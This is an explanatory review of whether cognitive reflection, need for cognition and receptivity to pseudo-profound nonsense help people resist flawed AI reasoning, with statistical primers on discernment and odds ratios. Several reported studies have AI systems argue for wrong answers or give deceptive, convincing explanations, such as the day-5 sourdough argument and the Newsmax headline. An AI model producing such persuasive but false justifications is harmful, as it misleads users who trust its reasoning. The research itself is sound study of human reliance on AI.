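# Do reflective thinkers resist bad AI reasoning? Cognitive reflection, need for cognition and receptivity to profound-sounding nonsense

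## What does it mean to be misled by AI reasoning, and how would a trait predict it?

Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, and they usually give reasons for their answers. Those reasons can be well written but unsound. Psychologists want to know who notices the flaws, and whether a few measurable habits of thought help people do so: checking a first answer, enjoying effortful thinking, and being unimpressed by grand but empty sentences.

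A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. On which day was the jar half full? Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put this question to volunteers and in some conversations had an AI system argue for day 5. It could argue that the starter grows from the first day and takes ten days to fill the jar, so half the time gives half the jar. Someone who bakes but has not thought about doubling since school may see nothing wrong with that. But a jar that is half full on day 5 is full on day 6. The right answer is day 9, one doubling before the jar is full.

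Here the reader has everything needed to find the mistake. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes an example where this is also true. According to a headline, the television network Newsmax planned to expand to profit from support for Trump and anger at Fox News. An AI system called the headline true because Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true of a network with no plans to expand, and a careful reader can notice this without knowing anything about Newsmax. Reflection alone will not expose an invented statistic, however, because the reader has to already know that it is wrong or look it up. We would therefore expect a trait that concerns thinking to help more against faulty inferences than against false facts.

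### What the studies count as being misled

Danry and colleagues measured belief by asking participants to rate a statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), showing them an AI system's verdict on it, and then letting them revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. In this kind of study, a deceptive explanation is an AI-generated justification for a false verdict, written to sound convincing. On this scale, people can be misled to different degrees. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a false headline has shifted towards error, even though they are now undecided rather than convinced.

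Other studies record the answer a person gives. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot they could choose to consult, which gave either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants who consulted it could follow it, by adopting its answer, or override it, by giving a different one. Jones and colleagues likewise recorded whether the final answer matched the one the AI had argued for, and also tracked confidence.

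An answer that matches the AI's does not prove influence, though, because someone who already thought "day 5" would have said so without any AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that compare people's answers before and after the advice. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, is how far a person moves toward the AI's answer, as a fraction of the original gap. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also sorts cases by whether the first answer was right. Keeping a correct first answer (day 9) against bad advice is correct self-reliance, while keeping a wrong one (day 5) against good advice is incorrect self-reliance.

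Other studies had participants judge the explanation itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said after each question whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) collected ratings of understanding, clarity and trust. The concern is adversarial helpfulness, a term *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) borrows from Ajwani and colleagues for an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right. These ratings need careful reading because an argument for day 5 can be clear, and a participant who rates it as clear is mistaken only if the question was about soundness.

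A reader can also approve of a bad explanation and still end up with the right answer. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. They describe an AI system that argued for the correct answer but put the height of Mount Everest on that scale at about 0.15 mm, when the true figure is around 0.04 mm. A reader who accepts the whole argument adopts the error along with the correct answer. A bored participant, on the other hand, can type in a chatbot's answer without believing any of it. A trait that predicts one of these outcomes may therefore have little to do with another, so it matters which one a study measured.

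### Why a trait might help

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a first answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. Day 5 is exactly such an answer, and a reflective person may notice that it came too easily and needs checking. (Researchers measure the tendency with the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers.)

Noticing that something may be wrong helps only if the person is willing to keep thinking. Need for cognition measures how much people say they enjoy effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. Someone who scores high may be more willing to work through the doublings day by day, but may still get the answer wrong.

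The remaining trait is receptivity to pseudo-profound statements, which are grammatical sentences that use impressive words but aren't intended to mean anything. Receptivity is how profound a person finds such statements on average. People with low receptivity may be less likely to mistake an impressive phrase in an AI's explanation for a reason. The sourdough argument is plainly worded, so it would be a poor test of this idea.

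### Discernment and blanket scepticism

If people who score high on one of these traits accept fewer flawed explanations, they might be spotting the flaws, or they might accept fewer explanations of any kind. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* set out to test the second possibility, with the hypothesis that people with higher CRT scores would believe fewer political claims whether or not the claims were true. Receptivity is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can rate empty statements low simply by rating every statement low.

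Discernment means accepting sound claims or reasoning more often than flawed ones, while blanket scepticism means accepting little of either. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, measures the two separately. Three hypothetical readers show why this is necessary. Each reads many AI explanations, some sound and some flawed.

| Reader | Accepts sound explanations | Accepts flawed explanations | Difference |
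|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| C | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

B rejects more of the flawed explanations than A does (70% versus 40%), but also more of the sound ones (40% versus 10%). Both reject flawed explanations 30 percentage points more often than sound ones, so by this measure B is no better than A at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory, which began in the study of the senses, gives a more exact comparison. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses it to separate the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to accept or reject claims. In this model, every explanation seems sound to the reader to some degree. Sound explanations seem sounder on average, but some unsound ones seem sounder than some sound ones. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above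 it. A strict reader and a lenient one may be equally able to tell sound explanations from unsound ones and differ only in where they set the threshold.

The measure of discernment, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the hit rate, which here means the share of sound explanations accepted, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of flawed ones accepted. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. For these readers z(90%) = 1.282, z(60%) = 0.253 and z(30%) = −0.524, which gives:

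- A: 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03
- B: 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78
- C: 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81

B comes out slightly below A, although the raw differences are equal. The bell curve thins out towards its ends, so going from 60% to 90% covers more distance along it than going from 30% to 60%. That gap means little, since it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. But the numbers do rule out the idea that B's many rejections reflect a better eye for flaws, which only C has.

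The criterion c measures the threshold. It is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, and a lower value means a more lenient reader. It is −0.77 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.38 for C. So A and B differ a lot in leniency but little in discernment.

A person who accepts every sound explanation has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. To avoid this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), where the task was to tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so that 10 out of 10 became 10.5 out of 11. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computed its hit and false-alarm rates only from cases in which the person's own decision differed from the AI's, since accepting advice one already agrees with reveals nothing.

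All of this requires a study to show people both correct and wrong AI output. A study that used only flawed explanations would produce only the second column of percentages in the table, where B and C are identical. A participant who rejected everything unread would get a perfect score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly notes that people can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance).

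A reader's accuracy also depends on how many of the explanations are sound, even if the reader's way of judging them stays the same. If half are sound, A and B both judge 65% of them correctly. If four in five are flawed, B reaches 68% and A only 50%. If four in five are sound, A reaches 80% and B 62%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* warns of this problem in its own data. Most of the AI answers that came with the less helpful explanations were wrong, so plain distrust looked like good judgement.

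### Reading the statistics

Scores on different traits come in different units. The CRT counts correct answers, while a need-for-cognition questionnaire measures how much people agree with statements about themselves. To compare traits, researchers use the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and someone exactly one standard deviation above it scores higher than about 84% of people. An effect "per standard deviation" is the difference in outcome between people whose scores are one standard deviation apart. For example, if people with average need for cognition adopt a wrong answer 50% of the time and the effect is minus 5 percentage points per standard deviation, people one standard deviation higher adopt it about 45% of the time.

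A correlation (r) describes how closely two scores move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. If r = 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the trait score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the outcome, with many exceptions. A correlation does not show that the trait causes the outcome. For example, people who score well on the CRT may catch flaws because they are good at reasoning problems generally, rather than because they are more reflective.

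Studies often report odds ratios when the outcome is yes or no. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. *What are the odds you will read this article?* gives the example of a die, where a six has a probability of 1 in 6 and odds of 1 to 5. Reader A accepts 60% of flawed explanations, so A's odds of accepting one are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Reader B accepts 30%, so B's odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. The odds ratio of B to A is 0.43/1.5 = 0.29, where 1 would mean no difference.

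Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. B accepts half as many flawed explanations as A, even though the odds ratio is 0.29. The same odds ratio also produces different changes in percentage points depending on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 0.8 per standard deviation lowers a 50% rate to 44%, but a 90% rate only to 88%.

Moderation is a difference in the size of an effect between people who score high and people who score low on a trait. The effect of interest here is the drop in acceptance when an explanation is flawed instead of sound, and a trait that brings discernment should make the drop bigger. In a statistical model this shows up as an interaction:

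$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 T + b_3 (S \times T)$$

Here p is the probability of accepting an explanation, S is 1 if the explanation is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and T is the trait score in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient b₂ measures how acceptance of flawed explanations changes with the trait, and b₃ measures how the gap between sound and flawed explanations changes with it. Shaw and Nave fitted models with this kind of interaction and reported odds ratios. Danry and colleagues also tested interactions, but their coefficients are in points on a five-point belief scale.

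Suppose A represents people with an average trait score, and people one standard deviation higher behave like either B or C. In both cases, the odds ratio for accepting flawed explanations is 0.29, which looks like strong protection. Only the interaction distinguishes the two cases. The odds of accepting a sound explanation are 6 times the odds of accepting a flawed one for A, 3.5 times for B and 21 times for C. The interaction is therefore 3.5/6 = 0.58 in the first case, a narrower gap than A's, and 21/6 = 3.5 in the second, a much wider one. In percentage points, however, A and B have the same 30-point gap, so there is no moderation between them. A small interaction can therefore appear or vanish with the choice of scale, but the difference between A and C appears on both scales.

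## What do tests of cognitive reflection and need for cognition measure?

The sourdough puzzle resembles a problem in the original Cognitive Reflection Test, which comes from Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In that problem, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48, and the question is when they covered half of it. The correct answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. One of the test's two other problems, about a bat and a ball, has become the standard example in research on reasoning.

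### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat, at a dollar more, costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and so

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2x = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

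In the standard account, a successful solver thinks of 10 cents, doubts it, checks it against the wording and works out the right answer. This account rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into quick processes that need little attention (System 1) and slower ones that need effort and learned rules (System 2). Frederick's example of System 1 is recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the room, and his example of System 2 is finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. The bat-and-ball problem also takes effort, but unlike the square root, it brings a wrong answer to mind first, which the solver has to resist.

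One explanation for the 10-cent answer, which Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Slower is not always better*, is that people swap the question for an easier one. They take the bat to cost $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball, which leaves 10 cents for the ball.

Frederick thought that many people who get the problem right also think of 10 cents first. Some of them had crossed out 10 cents in the margin next to 5 cents, and nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favor of 10. Those who answered 5 cents guessed that 62% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 10 cents guessed 92%, presumably because they had not noticed a trap. People also did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but 37 cents doesn't split into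 two parts as readily as $1.10 does.

### The test and its later versions

Scores on Frederick's test run from 0 to 3. He collected scores from 3,428 people in 35 studies, most of them American students, and the average was 1.24. A third scored 0 and 17% scored 3. Averages ranged from 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57 at the University of Toledo, where 64% scored 0. The test doesn't distinguish between people who score 0, which is one reason to want a longer one.

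Men scored higher than women on Frederick's cognitive reflection test (an average of 1.47 against 1.03), even among people with the same score on a college entrance test in maths. Two thirds of the top scorers were men and two thirds of those who scored zero were women, so a comparison of high and low scorers that ignores sex is partly a comparison of men and women. Frederick found no such gap in need for cognition or on a general ability test.

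Later researchers added problems and tried to remove the arithmetic. Thomson and Oppenheimer's four-item CRT-2 (2016) asks, for example, what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, but many people want to say first. Some studies mix numerical and non-numerical problems. *False memory and COVID-19*, a study of how people fall for fake news, used three of each. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's items rank people and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for these six items. That is respectable for so short a test.

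Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave an eight-item version to 4,407 people online. Five of the problems are shortened here, with the share of people who gave each answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drill and hammer cost $330, drill costs $300 more. Price of hammer? | $15 (26%) | $30 (67%) |
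| Chick doubles its weight daily, reaches a pound on day 12. When was it half a pound? | Day 11 (55%) | Day 6 (29%) |
| Toaster costs $100 at 20% off. Full price? | $125 (37%) | $120 (38%) |
| 30 elves wrap 30 gifts in 30 minutes. Time for 40 elves and 40 gifts? | 30 minutes (36%) | 40 minutes (59%) |
| 60 apples, green a third as common as red. How many green? | 15 (14%) | 20 (66%) |

The average score was 2.7 out of 8. The doubling problem was the easiest, and more than half of the participants solved it unaided. This matters for studies that use something like the sourdough puzzle to test whether an AI system can mislead people. The problems also differ in how often people give the tempting wrong answer. In one that the table leaves out, two people share a bottle of cider. Only 19% gave the most common wrong answer, while about half gave neither that answer nor the right one. Most people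 who miss that problem have failed to work it out, which is hard to describe as failing to resist a tempting answer.

### Do wrong answers come from not thinking?

Psychologists have often read a low CRT score as a sign of a "cognitive miser", someone who could solve the problems but does not bother to. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) made a well-known argument for this in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*. They found that the CRT predicted how well people avoided common reasoning errors, even after adjusting for intelligence and executive functioning (abilities such as holding back an impulse). The CRT therefore measured something that the other tests did not, and they conjectured that it was the tendency to save effort. Because this is an argument by elimination, it does not establish what the CRT was measuring that the other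 tests missed.

If people get the problems wrong because they stop thinking too soon, those who take longer should do better. Stupple and colleagues timed 391 British undergraduates on the original three problems and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. The miser account also predicts that correct answers take longer than the tempting wrong ones, but this did not hold for two of the three problems. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found no link between CRT scores and response times.

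Stupple and colleagues had explained in advance how such a result could arise. Some people try hard but lack the maths, some are good enough at maths to be both quick and right, and some spend their time justifying the tempting answer of 10 cents. The last group matters a good deal for AI explanations, because a chatbot that argues for the tempting answer gives them that justification ready-made.

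In 2023 researchers at the University of New South Wales asked the same question about people who believe very implausible things. They recruited 800 people online, half of whom had said they did not believe in climate change, and asked how strongly they believed that global warming is a hoax, that vaccines are harmful and someone is covering this up, and that the earth is flat. They classed people who rated at least one claim at 75 or more out of 100 as endorsers, and people who rated all of them below 50 as non-endorsers. The final sample, after exclusions, had 162 endorsers and 502 non-endorsers. Each had taken a seven-item CRT, made up of Frederick's three problems and the four from the CRT-2.

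Endorsers solved 3.35 problems on average and non-endorsers 4.39, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. If the miser account were right, endorsers should also have been faster, and a larger share of their mistakes should have been the tempting answer. But they were slower, with a median time of 183 seconds against 144 for non-endorsers. The tempting answer made up 73% of endorsers' mistakes and 70% of non-endorsers', a difference well within chance. Endorsers were also less likely to report that answers had "jumped out" at them (32% against 42%).

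The endorsers' extra 39 seconds may partly reflect age and schooling rather than more thought. The endorsers were older (42 on average, against 39), fewer of them had studied beyond secondary school, and slow readers take longer without reflecting more. Still, the extra time is hard to reconcile with the idea that endorsers simply accept the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers thought it more likely that endorsers lacked some of the knowledge and skills the problems require, such as numeracy. They also acknowledged that someone can work hard at a puzzle and still be lazy about claims on vaccines or the climate.

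The standard account also has trouble explaining correct answers. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, asked people to answer the bat-and-ball problem twice. They had to give the first answer under time pressure while doing a second task, which limited deliberation. They could then think for as long as they liked before answering again. Across seven studies, many of the people who ended up with 5 cents had already given that answer the first time. These people had no wrong answer to override, and Bago and De Neys suggest that they used the extra time to confirm their first answer.

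In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys used the same method to study what more able people do differently. Cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. So more able people correct themselves somewhat more often, but their advantage comes mainly from being right the first time. Researchers still dispute whether people reach those quick correct answers by solving the equation or by using a shortcut that happens to work.

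Two people can get the same high CRT score in different ways that the test doesn't distinguish, and the difference matters when a chatbot argues for a wrong answer. One person thinks of the correct answer, day 9, at once, so an argument for day 5 contradicts what she already believes. The other thinks of day 5 first, so she has to doubt her own answer after the chatbot has given the same one.

Frederick wrote in 2005 that a moment's reflection would be enough to show that 10 cents is wrong, but he later changed his mind. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies, with 72,310 participants, that tried various ways of getting people to reflect, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem. People often kept the wrong answer, and many did so even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

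In their 2024 study, Meyer and colleagues told participants which of the eight problems they had missed and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9, so participants corrected fewer than one in four of their mistakes, even though they no longer had to detect them. Some may not have tried very hard the second time, but unwillingness to check still looks like a partial explanation at best.

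### How much of it is arithmetic and intelligence?

If effort explains so little, the CRT may be just a short maths test. In Frederick's data, CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the maths part of the SAT, a college entrance test, at 0.24 with scores on the verbal part, and at 0.43 with scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general ability.

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, tried to separate reflection from calculation statistically. They measured reflection by whether people avoided the tempting answer, and calculation by whether those who avoided it found the right one. They concluded that the CRT measures calculation more than reflection. In their first study, reflection did not improve predictions of performance on other decision tasks once they accounted for calculation and numeracy. They also noted that checking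 an answer takes arithmetic. To see that 10 cents is wrong, you have to add $1.10 and $0.10 and notice that the sum isn't $1.10.

In the meta-analysis *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled up to 44 samples and 20,307 people for a single correlation. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variance in people's cognitive reflection scores. They found no sign of a separate reflection factor. The result was similar for verbal versions of the test, so scores are still related to intelligence when the problems don't involve numbers.

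The best defence of the test is the 2024 study, an adversarial collaboration designed jointly by researchers who disagreed. Two of the researchers, Attali and Bar-Hillel, had earlier argued that the CRT is just a maths test. The team gave everyone the eight CRT problems and eight ordinary maths problems from a graduate entrance exam, which were similarly difficult but had no tempting wrong answer. They then compared how well each test predicted four other outcomes. The table gives standardised coefficients, which are the number of standard deviations an outcome changes when one test score rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

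| Outcome | CRT | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Non-mathematical trick questions | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Choices about delay and risk | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Beliefs | 0.29 | 0.17 |

So the CRT carries information that the maths test lacks. This finding is surprisingly compatible with the meta-analysis. After correction for measurement error, the CRT and the maths test correlated at 0.88, so they shared about 77% of their variance (0.88 squared). Both groups of researchers find a very large overlap, but they disagree about whether the remainder should count as a separate construct.

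The row on beliefs is the most relevant to who accepts bad claims, but it is harder to interpret than the others. The belief scale combined acceptance of evolution with rejection of religion, of the paranormal and of meaningless but impressive sentences. Someone sceptical of everything would do rather well on it, because three of its four parts reward disbelief. Comparing people's first and second attempts at the problems doesn't make the result much clearer. If the CRT predicts an outcome because it measures spontaneous checking, the first score should predict that outcome better than the score after people have learned which answers were wrong. This was true for the trick questions (0.48 against 0.08) and for choices about delay and risk (0.28 against 0.02). For beliefs the two coefficients were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.23, though Meyer and colleagues note that these are averages and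 that results varied between individual items.

Another of their analyses supports the role of reflection more clearly. When they analysed the CRT, the maths test and the non-mathematical trick questions together, only the trick questions predicted beliefs. But a maths test is not a full intelligence test, and the trick questions may draw on verbal ability that it doesn't measure. The CRT probably measures mostly ability, along with some tendency to question an easy answer. Studies that report a CRT effect without measuring ability can't show which of the two explains it.

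### Familiar questions and borrowed answers

The problems work only if people haven't seen them before, and the bat-and-ball problem is now famous. In surveys, between 44% and 51% of research participants already knew the test. In the study of implausible beliefs, people who remembered at least one answer solved 4.95 of the seven problems on average, compared with 3.59 for the rest. Non-endorsers were more likely than endorsers to remember answers (41% against 27%), which might have explained their better scores. But the pattern stayed the same when the researchers removed everyone who remembered an answer. Białek and Pennycook (2017) likewise found that repeated exposure raises scores but leaves their correlations with other measures intact.

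Some people also look up the answers. In the same study, 23 of 687 people admitted searching the internet, and the researchers excluded them. Nobody knows how many others searched without admitting it, and chatbots make it easier to do. This could especially distort studies of reliance on AI, because the people readiest to hand their thinking to a chatbot would get high scores for reflection. A protective effect of reflection would then look smaller than it is.

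### Need for cognition

Questionnaires have no right answers for people to look up, though they have other problems. Cacioppo and Petty published the need for cognition scale in 1982 and defined the trait as a tendency to "engage in and enjoy thinking". They used "need" to mean a tendency rather than something people lack. Respondents rate statements such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". Agreeing with some of the other statements lowers the score.

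The first need for cognition scale had 34 items. Most studies use the 18-item version published in 1984. A newer six-item version has similar reliability and is convenient for experiments in which participants also have to talk to a chatbot.

Frederick gave the 18-item need for cognition scale and the CRT to 944 people and found a correlation of 0.22, so people who like thinking did only slightly better on the CRT. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average need for cognition would also be above average on the CRT, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Need for cognition also correlated less than the CRT did with the Wonderlic, a test of ability (0.19 against 0.43). That makes it a cleaner measure of motivation, as long as people describe themselves accurately.

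There is some reason to doubt that self-descriptions and puzzles measure the same thing. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found no correlation between cognitive reflection and self-reported diligence, perfectionism or prudence, all of which should go with careful checking. Stupple and colleagues similarly note that people who gave many tempting wrong answers on the CRT did not reliably report more faith in their intuitions.

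Thinking more does not always reduce errors. People high in need for cognition rely less on stereotypes and are less swayed by a person's looks, but they are more prone to some false memories. After studying a list with words such as "table" and "legs", they are more likely to believe "chair" was on it, because they have thought more about what the words have in common. The same habit might mislead them when an AI explanation leaves a gap for the reader to fill, although that is speculation.

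### Strong arguments, weak arguments

The main theory of how need for cognition affects persuasion is Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. When people are willing and able to do this, they take the central route, and their attitude depends on how good they find the arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and go by cues such as how attractive or credible the speaker is. People with a higher need for cognition should be more likely to take the central route.

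This predicts that the quality of an argument will matter more to people high in need for cognition than to people low in it. Suppose researchers give some people a strong case for a proposal and others a weak one. To use invented numbers, the strong case might persuade 60% of people low in need for cognition and the weak one 50%, while among people high in it the figures might be 75% and 35%. The people high in need for cognition are easier to persuade when the arguments are good and harder when they are bad. In the terms used earlier, the trait moderates the effect of argument quality, and it brings discernment without blanket scepticism.

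Findings that Cacioppo and colleagues reviewed in 1996 fit this prediction. Frederick lists several, including that people high in need for cognition are more influenced by the quality of an argument, remember more of what they read, and have more thoughts relevant to the task. He cautions that the same list could describe people who score high on almost any test of ability. People high in need for cognition also did better at arithmetic, anagrams and trivia, so some of the apparent effect of enjoying thought may come from being good at it.

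The prediction also depends on what makes an argument "strong". If researchers choose strong arguments by asking which ones other readers find convincing on reflection, then "strong" means persuasive, and a false argument can be strong. The case for day 5 is weak in this sense, but an explanation built on an invented statistic may be strong. A person high in need for cognition who reads such an explanation carefully might be more convinced than someone who skims it.

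Chatbots supply both cues and arguments. Cues such as fluent prose and a confident tone should matter most to people who don't enjoy thinking, while those who do should pay more attention to the arguments. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect need for cognition to protect people against flawed AI explanations. Need for cognition should help when people can find the flaw by examining the explanation, and do little, or even harm, when they can't.

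### Actively open-minded thinking

How much people enjoy thinking and how long they spend on it do not determine what they conclude. Someone who loves puzzles can spend three minutes on the bat-and-ball problem and use all of it to defend the wrong answer, 10 cents. Actively open-minded thinking, by contrast, is the disposition to look for other possible answers and for evidence against one's own, and to consider both fairly. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, for example by asking whether people should change their minds in response to new evidence.

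Actively open-minded thinking is a natural alternative to need for cognition because it concerns how people direct their thinking more than how much they think. Stupple and colleagues cite a model by Campitelli and Gerrans in which success on the Cognitive Reflection Test depends on both actively open-minded thinking and numerical ability. On that view, a solver must be willing to consider that 10 cents, the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem, may be wrong, and must have the skill to check. Other studies have found that people who hold implausible beliefs tend to score lower on open-minded thinking, but these people also tend to know less about science, so the correlation alone does not show which of the two matters.

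Open-mindedness could help or hurt someone using a chatbot. An open-minded person who has correctly answered day 9 will consider the AI's argument for day 5, and whether she keeps her answer depends on how well she can judge that argument. Someone who never reconsiders would keep the right answer without understanding the argument, but would also keep a wrong answer if the AI were right.

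## What does finding nonsense profound reveal about a person?

An open mind can also be uncritical, and some people find depth in almost anything they read. To study this uncritical openness, psychologists needed meaningless sentences, an idea they borrowed from a philosopher's account of bullshit.

In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that later became a short book, Harry Frankfurt describes a bullshitter as someone who wants to impress and does not care whether what he says is true. A car dealer who says that a car has had one owner, knowing that it has had three, is lying, and he has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. A dealer who says "one owner" without checking, because buyers like to hear it, is bullshitting, even if he happens to be right.

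### Ten sentences that mean nothing

Frankfurt's definition is about the speaker, whereas Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied who is impressed. They used an extreme kind of bullshit, sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which a computer had assembled at random from impressive words. The same words in the order "unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" would fool nobody, because they lack the correct grammar that suggests someone meant something.

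Their scale has ten such sentences from two websites. One site shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on healing and spirituality, and the other uses a list of New Age vocabulary. Participants think about what each sentence might mean and rate it from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Each participant's average rating is their receptivity score.

These instructions encourage people to be generous. They present the sentences as coming from "relevant websites", and four of the five ratings (2 to 5) mean at least "somewhat profound". Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume statements in a psychology study are meant to convey something. An average of 2 or 3 may therefore partly reflect politeness, so differences between people are more informative than the average.

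In the first study, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave the nonsense statements an average rating of 2.6. About a quarter of the students averaged above 3, and 18% averaged below 2. Receptivity correlated at −0.33 with a seven-item CRT and at −0.37 with a vocabulary test, so vocabulary predicted receptivity at least as well as reflection did. This makes sense because someone who knows what "exponential" means can see that "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" doesn't use the word's meaning.

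The second study, with 187 Americans online, added some of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness. Participants found the tweets slightly more profound than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), but people who rated one kind as more profound tended to do the same for the other (r = 0.88). The researchers replaced the CRT with problems that test for common reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, and again found that better reasoners were less receptive (−0.34). Receptivity also correlated with vocabulary (−0.30), fluid intelligence (−0.27) and belief in the paranormal (0.35). People who said they trusted their intuition were more receptive (0.30), but people who said they enjoyed thinking, which is what need for cognition measures, were not clearly less receptive, as the correlation of −0.13 could easily be chance.

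Some readers may have good reasons to find meaning in these sentences. Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, describe Dalton's objection that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" could make sense to a Buddhist. Pennycook and colleagues replied that a sentence is bullshit because of how its sender produced it, whatever a reader sees in it. Their reply is consistent with Frankfurt's account, but it doesn't show that the reader has made a mistake, because random words sometimes express a sensible thought. Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, used a Swedish version in which the highest-rated nonsense sentence was "Health and tolerance provides creativity for the future", which a politician could say sincerely.

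### Too generous or unable to tell?

Pennycook and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might find nonsense profound. The first is a readiness to accept anything as meaningful. They cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people have to believe a statement to understand it, and that disbelieving it takes further effort. They also cite a 1949 demonstration in which Forer gave his psychology students what looked like individual personality sketches. All the students received the same sketch, copied from an astrology book, and each accepted at least 8 of its 13 statements.

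The other possible reason is that people don't notice when a sentence is meaningless. A reader who can't work out what a sentence means may conclude that it is too deep for them. Pennycook and colleagues expected reflective people to consider that the sentence might not mean anything.

To separate these explanations, researchers also need ratings of meaningful sentences. A generous reader will rate everything highly, while a reader who can't detect missing meaning will overrate only the nonsense. In their third study, Pennycook and colleagues therefore included motivational quotations, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence". They calculated each person's sensitivity by subtracting the person's average rating of the nonsense from their average rating of the quotations.

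Receptivity and sensitivity can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Suppose Ana rates the nonsense 3.2 for profundity on average and the quotations 4.6, while Ben rates them 1.8 and 2.1. Ben's receptivity is lower, so he looks harder to fool. But Ana's sensitivity, the difference between her two averages, is 1.4, while Ben's is only 0.3. She finds both kinds of sentence more profound than he does, but she also distinguishes between them more clearly.

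Sensitivity also has a weakness, because people can understand a motivational quotation without liking it. Ben may understand that a river wears down rock by persistence and still find the thought trite. Giving a quotation a low rating is a matter of taste, unlike rejecting a sound argument, so sensitivity is only a rough measure of discernment.

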